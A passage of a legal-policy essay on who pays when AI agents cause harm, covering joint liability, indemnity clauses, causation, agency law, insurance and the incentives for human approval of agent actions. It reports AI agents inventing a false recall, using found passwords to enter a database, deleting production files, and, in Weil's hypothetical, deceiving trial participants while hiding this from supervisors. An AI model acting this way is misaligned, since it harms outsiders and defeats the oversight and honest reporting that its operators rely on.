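| Distributor | 50% | $75,000 | $107,143 |
| Vendor | 30% | $45,000 | $0 |
| Developer | 20% | $30,000 | $42,857 |

In California, defendants who share the blame for an economic loss are jointly and severally liable, so the rival can collect the whole $150,000 from any of them. A company that pays more than its share can seek the excess from the others. If one is insolvent, the rest divide its share in proportion to their own fault, which here is five to two.

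For non-economic losses in an injury case, such as pain and suffering, California instead makes each defendant pay only its own percentage, so the victim bears an insolvent defendant's share. In a state that applied this rule to economic losses too, the rival would recover only $105,000 if the vendor had no money.

Joint liability makes the developer worth suing even when its share of the fault is small. If the distributor and the vendor both went bankrupt, the developer would owe the full $150,000 despite bearing only 20% of the fault. But if a court decides that only the distributor owed the rival anything, the distributor pays the rival the full amount regardless of how fault is divided.

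### Indemnity clauses

Companies can change who finally bears a loss through an indemnity clause, in which one party to a contract promises to cover certain costs for the other. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide by the law firm FKKS, lists contracts as one of four ways to allocate responsibility for an AI agent, along with agency law, product liability and statutes.

Suppose the vendor's standard terms require customers to cover any claim arising from their use of the agent. After the vendor pays its $45,000, it can demand that money from the distributor, whose cost rises to $120,000. If the developer has a similar clause in its contract with the vendor, it can recover its $30,000 from the vendor, which may be able to pass that cost on to the distributor too. The distributor could end up paying the whole $150,000, although the jury found it only half at fault. A large retailer with more bargaining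 power might instead get a clause that requires the vendor to cover the retailer.

The contracts don't affect the rival, which didn't sign them and can still collect from anyone the court holds liable. An indemnity's value also depends on whether the company that gave it can pay. If the distributor goes bankrupt, the vendor and the developer must pay the rival and can't collect on the distributor's indemnity.

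California courts usually require clear wording before they let a company shift the cost of its own active negligence by contract. But section 1714.46 restricts only what a defendant can argue against the plaintiff and doesn't mention private contracts, so a vendor that can't avoid liability by blaming its agent may still be able to make its customer pay. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void some of these contract clauses, but only those that protect frontier developers.

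### Which step caused the loss

The example assumes that the emails cost the rival exactly $150,000. A real rival would have to prove that amount, and the agent's other actions would make that harder. The distributor has 36,000 filters it doesn't need, so it might cut its prices to get rid of them. Some customers would then leave the rival because of the false recall and others because of the lawful discount, but only losses from the false recall would count toward the claim.

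Tracing an action to its source can also be difficult. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard, who describes an agent that splits a task among thousands of specialized subagents, so that no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions afterward. Even a developer with excellent records may be slow to notice what its agents have done. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

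A log of an agent's commands is good evidence of what happened, and much stronger evidence than the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the data, it listed the rules it had broken, and Crane treated this as a confession. But a language model asked to explain its actions produces a plausible answer, which may not describe what led to them.

### Foreseeing the path

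A defendant can nearly always say that nobody could have predicted the exact series of steps the agent took. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about physical injuries, Abungu (2026) rejects the argument that harm was unforeseeable merely because the causal path was new, complex or obscure. Abungu wants courts to use broad categories that favor plaintiffs when deciding whether a duty exists. To keep liability from extending too far, courts would then examine the details when they consider breach and proximate cause.

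A hypothetical example shows why foreseeability should not depend on the exact path an agent took. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one harmful act is about 18%. Each additional step makes harm of some kind easier to foresee, even though it makes any particular sequence of steps less likely.

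News of earlier accidents helps plaintiffs too. Five months after the PocketOS incident, Sead Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reported that another coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. A company whose agent now deletes important files will struggle to claim that this was unexpected. Jorge Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may even treat unexpected behavior as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

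But a negligence claim would still fail if the distributor had taken every reasonable precaution and some risk remained. Donald Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate in that situation. Porcaro would apply the strict liability that covers ultrahazardous activities, but that wouldn't obviously help the rival or the supplier, because such liability has traditionally covered physical harm.

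### Agents that respond to other agents

The distributor's customers may have their own AI purchasing agents. If those agents read the false recall notice and immediately cancel their orders with the rival, the loss depends on software at perhaps a hundred companies. The cancellations would probably be foreseeable, because a recall notice naturally makes people stop buying. The distributor therefore can't easily treat them as a superseding cause, though it could argue that any sensible buyer would have checked.

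The origin of the false claim may be harder to establish. The distributor's agent might have repeated a claim from a supplier's sales agent, which might have misread a website. Each company could then say that its software had relied on information from someone else.

Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues propose classifying AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organization can be held accountable for them. They borrow from medieval English law, which treated dogs with owners differently from foxes and wolves. The purchasing agent resembles a dog with an owner, since the distributor plainly put it to work. But the classification doesn't determine how much the owner, the breeder and the trainer should each pay.

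### Objective standards for software

Ayres and Balkin think current AI agents lack intentions of the kind humans have, so a law that requires intent might give immunity to anyone who uses AI. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that where the law requires a human to have acted knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use the program should instead have to act reasonably.

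The supplier would benefit most. It could win by showing that the distributor had carelessly let the agent use any password it found, and it would not have to prove that anyone wanted to enter the database. Likewise, the rival could sue for trade libel if the distributor had unreasonably allowed the agent to send mass emails that nobody checked.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires proof of a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. For example, people might avoid criticizing a politician if an honest mistake could ruin them. Software has no such freedom to protect, and it doesn't feel the fear of a lawsuit that can keep people silent.

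One objection is that the stricter standard can still deter the company using the software. A small manufacturer that has an AI write product comparisons might stop mentioning competitors at all. Ayres and Balkin reduce this problem by mostly applying ordinary defamation law to a human who decides to publish what an AI wrote. The stricter standard would then mainly affect messages that no human reviewed, where it is easier to justify.

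Ramakrishnan disagrees that AI lacks intentions. He argues that an agent that pursues ends in service of its goals has an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026) similarly proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional, without making the AI a legal person. On this view, the purchasing agent may well have intended to open the database, but a court would still need a reason to attribute that intention to the distributor.

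### Software in agency law

Agency law makes a company answer for people who act on its behalf, but the definition of agency in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, quoted by Desai (2026), requires one "person" to agree that another person will act for them. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when the program malfunctions in a way that nobody anticipated.

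Treating the agent as an instrument defeats the argument that someone else acted, because the distributor itself placed the order, sent the emails and opened the database, using software. But it doesn't determine what the distributor must have known to be liable. A person whose drill breaks and injures a neighbor is typically liable only if they were careless, and the distributor can argue that the same rule should apply to its agent.

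Another objection is that AI agents raise problems that drills don't. Kolt (2026) identifies several that human agents also raise: they know things their employer doesn't, use their own discretion, and may not be loyal. He warns that the usual solutions, such as incentives and monitoring, might not work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that lawyers and computer scientists have both studied incomplete instructions, but computer scientists have paid less attention to loyalty and to outsiders who deal with an agent. For example, "cut costs" is an incomplete instruction, but a human buyer would understand that it doesn't include lying about a rival, who is an outsider.

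### Vicarious liability for deployers

Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) proposes treating AI as an employee for liability purposes. The distributor would then pay for any tort its agent committed on the job, however carefully it had chosen and supervised the agent. The distributor could no longer win by showing that no human had known about the emails.

Employers aren't liable for everything an employee does, so the distributor would next argue that the agent had acted outside its job. Courts distinguish a detour, which is a minor departure from the job, from a frolic, which is a major one for which the employer isn't liable. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies both this distinction and strict product liability to what it calls autonomous drift.

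Under the Restatement, an employee's act is outside the job when it is part of an independent course of conduct and the employee doesn't intend that conduct to serve the employer at all. Ramakrishnan considers an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. He thinks it would be a considerable stretch to make the user pay for the fraud. The distributor's position is weaker than that user's, because the false recall could win it customers and the supplier's prices could help it cut costs.

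Ramakrishnan also objects that a court would need something to compare an agent with to decide whether it was negligent. The court could compare the 40,000-filter order with the mistakes of human buyers or with those of other purchasing agents, and the two comparisons might give different answers. If nearly every distributor used the same model, its typical mistakes would start to look normal.

Liability could also depend on irrelevant technical details. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user tells one chatbot something that suggests she is suicidal, and a week later a different chatbot from the same developer gives her dangerous information. Neither chatbot had both the warning and the conversation in which it mattered. The purchasing agent could have the same problem if one subagent learned that there had been no recall and another wrote the emails. It would be strange for the rival's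 claim to fail because the vendor had divided the work between two programs.

Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability would help victims like the rival, whose purely financial losses negligence law does not currently cover. But he would rather change negligence law so that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. A plaintiff could then get a case to a jury by showing what the agent did, without further evidence that the developer had been careless. He finds some support in a New York ruling that let investors sue a bank for negligently supervising an employee who had defrauded them, even though their loss was purely financial.

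His proposal would let the rival and the supplier sue the developer, which is probably the company most able to pay. But it would not entirely avoid the question of what the software knew. A human who sends a false recall notice commits trade libel if they know it is false, but usually not if they honestly confused two brands of filter. The rival would have to show that the agent's behavior was more like the lie than the mistake.

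## What the rules encourage companies to do about oversight

The distributor whose purchasing agent invented a recall could have paid somebody to read the agent's emails before they went out. Economic models of liability assume that a company decides whether to take such a precaution by comparing the cost with the damages it expects to avoid. Real companies estimate both badly and also care about their reputation, but the comparison helps to show when an autonomy claim would affect oversight.

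### A reviewer for $30,000 a year

Suppose a firm's AI agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a stranger to lose $1 million. The firm can have an employee approve the agent's important actions, which costs $30,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%.

Without approval, the expected loss (the chance multiplied by the amount) is $50,000 a year. With approval, it falls to $10,000, and the employee's time costs another $30,000, for a total of $40,000. Under strict liability the firm pays for every accident, so it requires approval because that costs less overall.

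Now suppose the firm can defeat half of the claims by arguing that the agent acted on its own. Without approval, it expects to pay $25,000 in damages. With approval, it expects to pay $5,000 in damages plus $30,000 for the approval process, so it saves $10,000 by leaving the agent unsupervised.

Under negligence, the firm pays damages only if it was careless. If courts accept approval as reasonable care, a firm that adopts it spends $30,000 and owes no damages.

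A firm that has only $400,000 can't lose more than that, however much damage its agent does. This weakens its incentive to oversee the agent, even if the law gives it no defense.

| Situation | Yearly cost without approval | Yearly cost with approval | Does the firm adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, autonomy defense works half the time | $25,000 | $35,000 | No |
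| Negligence | $50,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, autonomy defense works half the time | $25,000 | $30,000 | No |
| Strict liability, firm can pay only $400,000 | $20,000 | $34,000 | No |
| Negligence, firm can pay only $400,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | No |

Negligence gives the firm a stronger reason to adopt approval, because approval ends its liability under negligence but cuts it by only four-fifths under strict liability. To change the firm's decision, the defense would have to succeed more than 40% of the time under negligence, compared with more than 25% under strict liability.

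### What a ban on the claim can change

California's legislators had this kind of incentive in mind. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that immunity from liability discourages careful planning, and the bill's author said banning the defense would encourage companies to vet AI products before using them. If the defense really worked half the time, the ban would lead the firm to adopt approval under either rule.

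But no AI developer is known to have defeated a lawsuit by arguing that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which a developer had tried this defense and found none. The developers all said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks claiming the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent would invite punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation for the victim's losses.

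If the defense works in only one case in twenty, the firm will require approval with or without a ban. The ban could still matter if executives overestimate how often the defense works, since a firm that wrongly expects to win half its cases will skip approval.

A ban on the defense doesn't help when victims aren't fully compensated for other reasons. If half of them never find out that an AI agent caused their loss, the firm expects to pay the same amount as if the defense worked half the time. If negligence law doesn't cover the loss, as with much purely financial harm, the firm expects to pay nothing. A firm with only $400,000 can't pay $1 million in damages even if the defense is banned.

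### How much to use AI

Even with approval, the agent causes an expected $10,000 of harm a year. The firm pays for that harm under strict liability but not under negligence, which affects how many agents it runs.

Suppose each agent earns the firm $35,000 a year before the costs of approval and accidents. Under negligence the firm makes $5,000 on each agent and will want more of them, while under strict liability it loses $5,000 on each and won't run any. If nobody else benefits, strict liability gives the better result, because each agent costs society $40,000 and produces $35,000.

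Ramakrishnan gives the classic example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians however carefully he drives, but few judges would let a jury find the detour negligent.

Gabriel Weil thinks negligence law has a serious weakness when applied to advanced AI. If nobody knows how to predict or prevent a model's harmful behavior, he argues, a court can't point to a reasonable precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites the British judge Lord Reid, who wrote in 1951 that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there.

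Ramakrishnan is probably right about a model that its developer should have known was dangerous. His reply is less convincing for the firm with the $35,000 agents, because a jury is unlikely to find the firm careless for running another carefully supervised agent.

Strict liability can also deter worthwhile activity. If each agent saves customers $10,000 a year that the firm can't charge them for, the agent is worth $45,000 and costs $40,000, but the firm won't run it because it receives only $35,000. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would rather keep strict liability and subsidize the useful activity. He adds that strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new precautions, while negligence requires only established ones.

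One advantage of negligence lawsuits is that plaintiffs must investigate what a company knew and how it tested its product. Ramakrishnan cites studies of other industries which found that damage to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it paid, and another study which found that private lawsuits had helped bring about car recalls.

### Disasters that no company could pay for

For the largest risks, every developer is like the firm with $400,000. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion, whose model could cause $200 billion of damage, choosing among three safety programs. The totals below are calculated from his figures.

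| Program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost to the developer under strict liability | Total expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive program, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would do better, because a careful developer could hope to persuade a jury and stay in business. On his figures, the rule would lead the developer to choose the advanced program, which would cost $50 million in total if it counted as reasonable care. It wouldn't lead the developer to choose the comprehensive program, because a developer with the basic one expects to pay only $50 million in damages and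 won't spend another $190 million to avoid them.

He accepts that the problem remains severe under negligence. He also warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment might take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to pay it. In 2024 he suggested that detailed regulation might be premature, but he now considers it urgent.

Weil would instead make developers pay for disasters that nearly happened. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, for a total of $10 million.

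A jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so Weil would award each participant $20 million in punitive damages. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had money.

There are several objections:

- **Current law.** Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the victims' losses. Here the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.
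- **The estimate.** Nobody has a reliable way to arrive at 0.2%, and a jury that chose 0.02% would award a tenth as much. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and must do so before they have seen a system fail.
- **Rare warnings.** An award of $2 billion matches the risk only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion, which the developer might not be able to pay. Weil concedes that his proposal works poorly if small accidents rarely precede large ones.
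- **The wrong precautions.** Developers might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a disaster less likely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this concern. He wants the size of the award to depend heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the larger risk.

Such awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. Weil's other proposal avoids some of these problems by requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer or the developer's investors agreed to cover the risk.

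### Approvals that nobody reads

The reviewer in the first calculation reads what she approves. Suppose the firm instead has her click "approve" on everything without reading it, which takes $3,000 worth of her time and prevents no accidents. If a court accepts this as reasonable care, the firm saves $27,000 and strangers still lose an expected $50,000 a year.

A negligence rule produces this result when courts check only that somebody approved the action. Under strict liability, the company would be wasting $3,000 on the clicking. *Acting with AI* suggests a better test for negligence, which is whether the reviewer was in a position to exercise meaningful judgment.

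A duty to keep logs would help courts apply that test. A reviewer who approved 2,000 requests in an eight-hour day, or one every 14 seconds, probably wasn't reading them. The firm could also add obviously bad requests to the queue and record how many she catches. Without such evidence, she might become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for an agent she had no time to supervise.

### Tests that create evidence

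A company's records can help or hurt its defense. Baker Botts advises companies to keep test results, monitoring logs, evidence of human oversight and a history of model updates, because California's ban on the defense that an AI acted on its own makes the remaining defenses more important. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that better documentation can make AI development both safer and cheaper. It also argues that voluntary safety standards already carry legal force, because US courts consider what practice is reasonable, not just what is common.

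A test that reveals a danger also proves that the company knew about it. In a negligence case, that knowledge can lead a court to treat an accident as recklessness and expose the company to punitive damages. Anthropic searched its old test runs for intrusions, which a company worried only about lawsuits might not have done.

Even under strict liability, as Ramakrishnan points out, the victim has to prove which system caused the harm. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, its logs may show that a hacker used it. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, the victim may never find out which system was used. Strict liability therefore encourages developers to choose the riskier kind of release. Negligence does too, but a jury deciding a negligence claim might find that choice careless.

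Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harm, disclose it or hire independent evaluators. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 is more modest and requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) favor this approach in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, but they note that the act caps penalties at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people, so companies that weigh only the fine may not take the act very seriously.

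### Small deployers and withdrawn services

A vendor can use an indemnity clause to move the $1 million risk to a shop that has only $400,000. If the shop decides whether to supervise the agent, it will skip approval that a richer company would have paid for. This can happen under either negligence or strict liability, as long as the law lets companies reallocate losses by contract.

Small customers can rarely refuse such terms. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that software companies routinely disclaim all liability in contracts that consumers can't negotiate. Courts stopped enforcing similar disclaimers for physical products in the twentieth century but still accept them for software. A legislature could void these clauses or require the vendor to insure the risk. Requiring companies to keep logs would help less, because a shop that can't pay for an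 accident has little reason to worry about evidence against it.

Baker Botts advises deployers to review indemnities and liability caps in their contracts, but nobody appears to have measured whether vendors' terms have changed since California's ban took effect.

Liability may also lead companies to withdraw useful services. Strict liability does this when much of the benefit goes to other people, as with the agent that saves customers $10,000. Negligence can do it if courts hold an agent built for a particular field to a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that large developers might then avoid building specialized agents. Patients might ask a general chatbot for medical advice because nobody offers a medical one. Courts could reduce this problem by applying the same standard to any agent that a company promotes for medical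 use.

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could cost consumers more than it saves them. Someone injured by a robot often has health insurance already. If the robot's maker must insure against the same injury, its customers pay for a second policy through higher prices. The argument is theoretical, and it is weaker the more accidents strict liability would prevent.

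### Insurers' exclusions and new policies

Insurance can strengthen or weaken a firm's incentive to supervise an agent. For example, requiring approval for the agent's actions might cost a firm $30,000 a year. An insurer that knows the risks might charge the firm about $50,000 a year without approval and $10,000 with it, and the firm would then adopt approval because the lower premium more than covers the cost. If the insurer charges the same price either way, the firm saves $30,000 a year by skipping approval.

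According to Schwarcz and Wolff, cyber insurers assess customers with questionnaires that miss important technical details, and set most premiums by revenue or industry. Insurers often don't know which safeguards work, partly because lawyers who oversee investigations sometimes keep that information out of the record in case somebody sues. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance did little to reduce risk, and predict that AI insurers may likewise demand "symbolic safeguards".

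Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more optimistic, crediting nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts could be right, since insurers can easily demand a simple safeguard even if they can't assess a whole company. Insurers might start by requiring a human to confirm before an AI agent deletes data.

The best data so far concern policies that exclude AI, though an insurer that files an exclusion with regulators may never use it. The insurance data company Insuraviews studied more than 40,000 forms that US insurers filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the filings on generative AI exclusions. Regulators had approved just over 41% of those filings and rejected fewer than 1%,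 in some cases because the wording was too broad.

Insurance Journal (2026) describes three standard exclusions for business liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, arising from generative AI. One of the people who wrote the exclusions said in July that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. A lawyer quoted in the same article expects insurers to adopt them quickly, though she thinks some will charge more instead of refusing cover.

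By November the trade press was more definite. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading and that most customers hadn't checked their policies. Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, and she says many companies have lost cover without knowing it. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has an interest in the problem. Neither article establishes how many policies have changed.

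An insurance exclusion gives a wealthy firm more reason to supervise its agent, because the firm must now pay for accidents itself. A firm with only $400,000 in assets still has too little reason to, and its victims lose the insurance money. A firm that doesn't know about the exclusion won't change anything until its insurer rejects a claim.

Some start-ups are selling the missing cover. Harbor raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This could work better than a questionnaire, since Harbor would see what the agents do and lose money if it failed to block bad actions. There don't yet appear to be published results on whether it reduces accidents.

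Companies will buy such insurance mainly if they expect to pay for the harm their agents do. Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. No study appears to have measured whether California's ban or any other liability rule has changed how closely companies supervise AI agents.
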